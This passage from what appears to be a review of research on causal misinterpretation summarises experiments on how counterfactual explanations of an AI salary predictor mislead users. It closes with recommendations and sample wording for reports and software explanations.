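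In a second experiment, Tešić and Hahn tried to correct the effect. They drew on work by Irving and colleagues on correcting statistical misinformation in the media, and on research into health warnings. The 271 participants formed the same three groups, and half of each group also read a note. In the explanation group, the note stated that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it, and that the explanations were about those correlations. Participants who were given the note saw it before they began and again before they answered the questions.

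Without the note, people who read the counterfactuals again recommended the changes most strongly. This time, people who saw only the prediction also recommended them more strongly than the control group did. The note weakened the recommendations of people who read the counterfactuals to about the level of those who saw only the prediction. It had no reliable effect on the other groups or on any of the other answers.

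The note worked, but the conditions were favorable because people read it repeatedly and answered immediately. It also seems to have lowered recommendations for almost all the factors, perhaps including some that do affect pay. Tešić and Hahn did not test whether it would still work a week later or on a subject less familiar than salaries.

People may like counterfactual explanations more than their usefulness justifies. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, had 127 people learn to predict the decisions of a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of five. Others read causal explanations, for example that he was over the limit because he had drunk five units, and others read only the decision. Counterfactual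 explanations improved predictions compared with the decision alone, but no more than causal explanations did. People still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying than the causal ones and trusted them more.

Warren and colleagues' participants were fairly safe in reading the explanations as causal, because drinking less lowers blood alcohol. In Tom's case, many of the factors resulted from salary or were unrelated to it. A designer therefore needs to know whether the inputs cause the outcome, and user satisfaction is not evidence that they do.

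Software can also explain a prediction with feature-importance scores, which rank the inputs by how much each contributed to it. Like counterfactuals, these scores describe the software, so a high score for haircuts would not mean that haircuts raise pay. Users may well make the same mistake with these scores, but Tešić and Hahn tested only counterfactuals.

### Recommendations

Reports of an association should show what happened without the possible cause. A report on a pill, for example, should state how many people recovered and how many did not, both with the pill and without it. Telling readers to compare the two recovery rates may also help, although Vinas and colleagues' instructions worked mainly by changing the number of patients that participants treated. Kale and colleagues' results suggest that a plain table will work as well as an elaborate chart, and that the comparison should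 be visible without a click.

Showing all four cells guards against seeing an association that isn't there, but it doesn't stop people from reading a real one as causal and may even encourage them to. Breakfasts per week and grades have many values, so a writer has to divide them into groups to make a four-cell table. Xiong and colleagues' participants drew causal conclusions most often from text and bars that divided the data into two groups. For variables with many values, a scatterplot with a sentence about its limits may be safer, but this is an inference from their first experiment and hasn't been tested.

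Charts, headlines and software explanations should name a specific rival explanation, because few people think of one unprompted. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, people mentioned a third variable in at most 31% of their written answers, whatever the format. A worksheet on alternative explanations helped Seifert and colleagues' students, but a single sentence will probably help less, since skeptics' arguments made only a small difference in Hill and colleagues' survey.

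**Writers should state how researchers gathered the data and what follows from that.** The restaurant study suggests that the word "survey" is not enough, so writers should also explain whether the procedure ruled out other explanations, as Steffens and colleagues' reports did. A journalist could write that the researchers did not decide who ate breakfast, so the students who ate it may have differed in other ways. That wording is untested, and explaining random assignment did not help people who saw invented patients one at a time.

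Careful wording helps, but it isn't reliable. Adams and colleagues' experiments suggest that "linked to" is better than "increases" for a correlational study, and that "might increase" is no safer than "linked to." Advice placed next to an association can turn it into a causal claim. The order of two nouns matters less when readers know what the nouns mean.

The placement of variables on a chart's axes may also suggest which is the cause. In Xiong and colleagues' first experiment, everyone who drew a causal conclusion treated the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause. The researchers never swapped the axes, so people may have been following common sense about breakfast and grades rather than the layout. Until someone tests this, a designer could reasonably avoid putting the suspected cause on the horizontal axis by default.

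A warning that correlation is not causation can leave readers thinking that a causal link is impossible, as may have happened with some of Stevens and colleagues' students. A report should therefore say that a causal link is possible and mention any other evidence for or against it. This recommendation is an inference from the students' mistake, not the result of an experiment on reports.

An explanation of a software prediction should state that it describes what the program would do with different inputs, not what would happen in the world. Tešić and Hahn's second experiment supports adding such a note to counterfactuals about salary. Adding it to feature-importance scores and language-model summaries is reasonable but untested.

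A report on breakfast, with invented figures, could combine most of this advice:

> In a survey, 60 of 100 students who usually ate breakfast had high grades, compared with 40 of 100 who usually skipped it. The researchers did not decide who ate breakfast, and students who eat it may also sleep more. Breakfast might improve grades, but this survey cannot show whether it does.

For Tom's salary, the software could display this:

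> If you enter "expensive haircuts," the program will predict a higher salary because people with expensive haircuts tend to earn more. This does not mean that an expensive haircut would raise your pay.

Neither example has been tested as a whole. An experimenter could compare each with a version that leaves out one sentence by asking readers whether a causal link is established, possible or ruled out.
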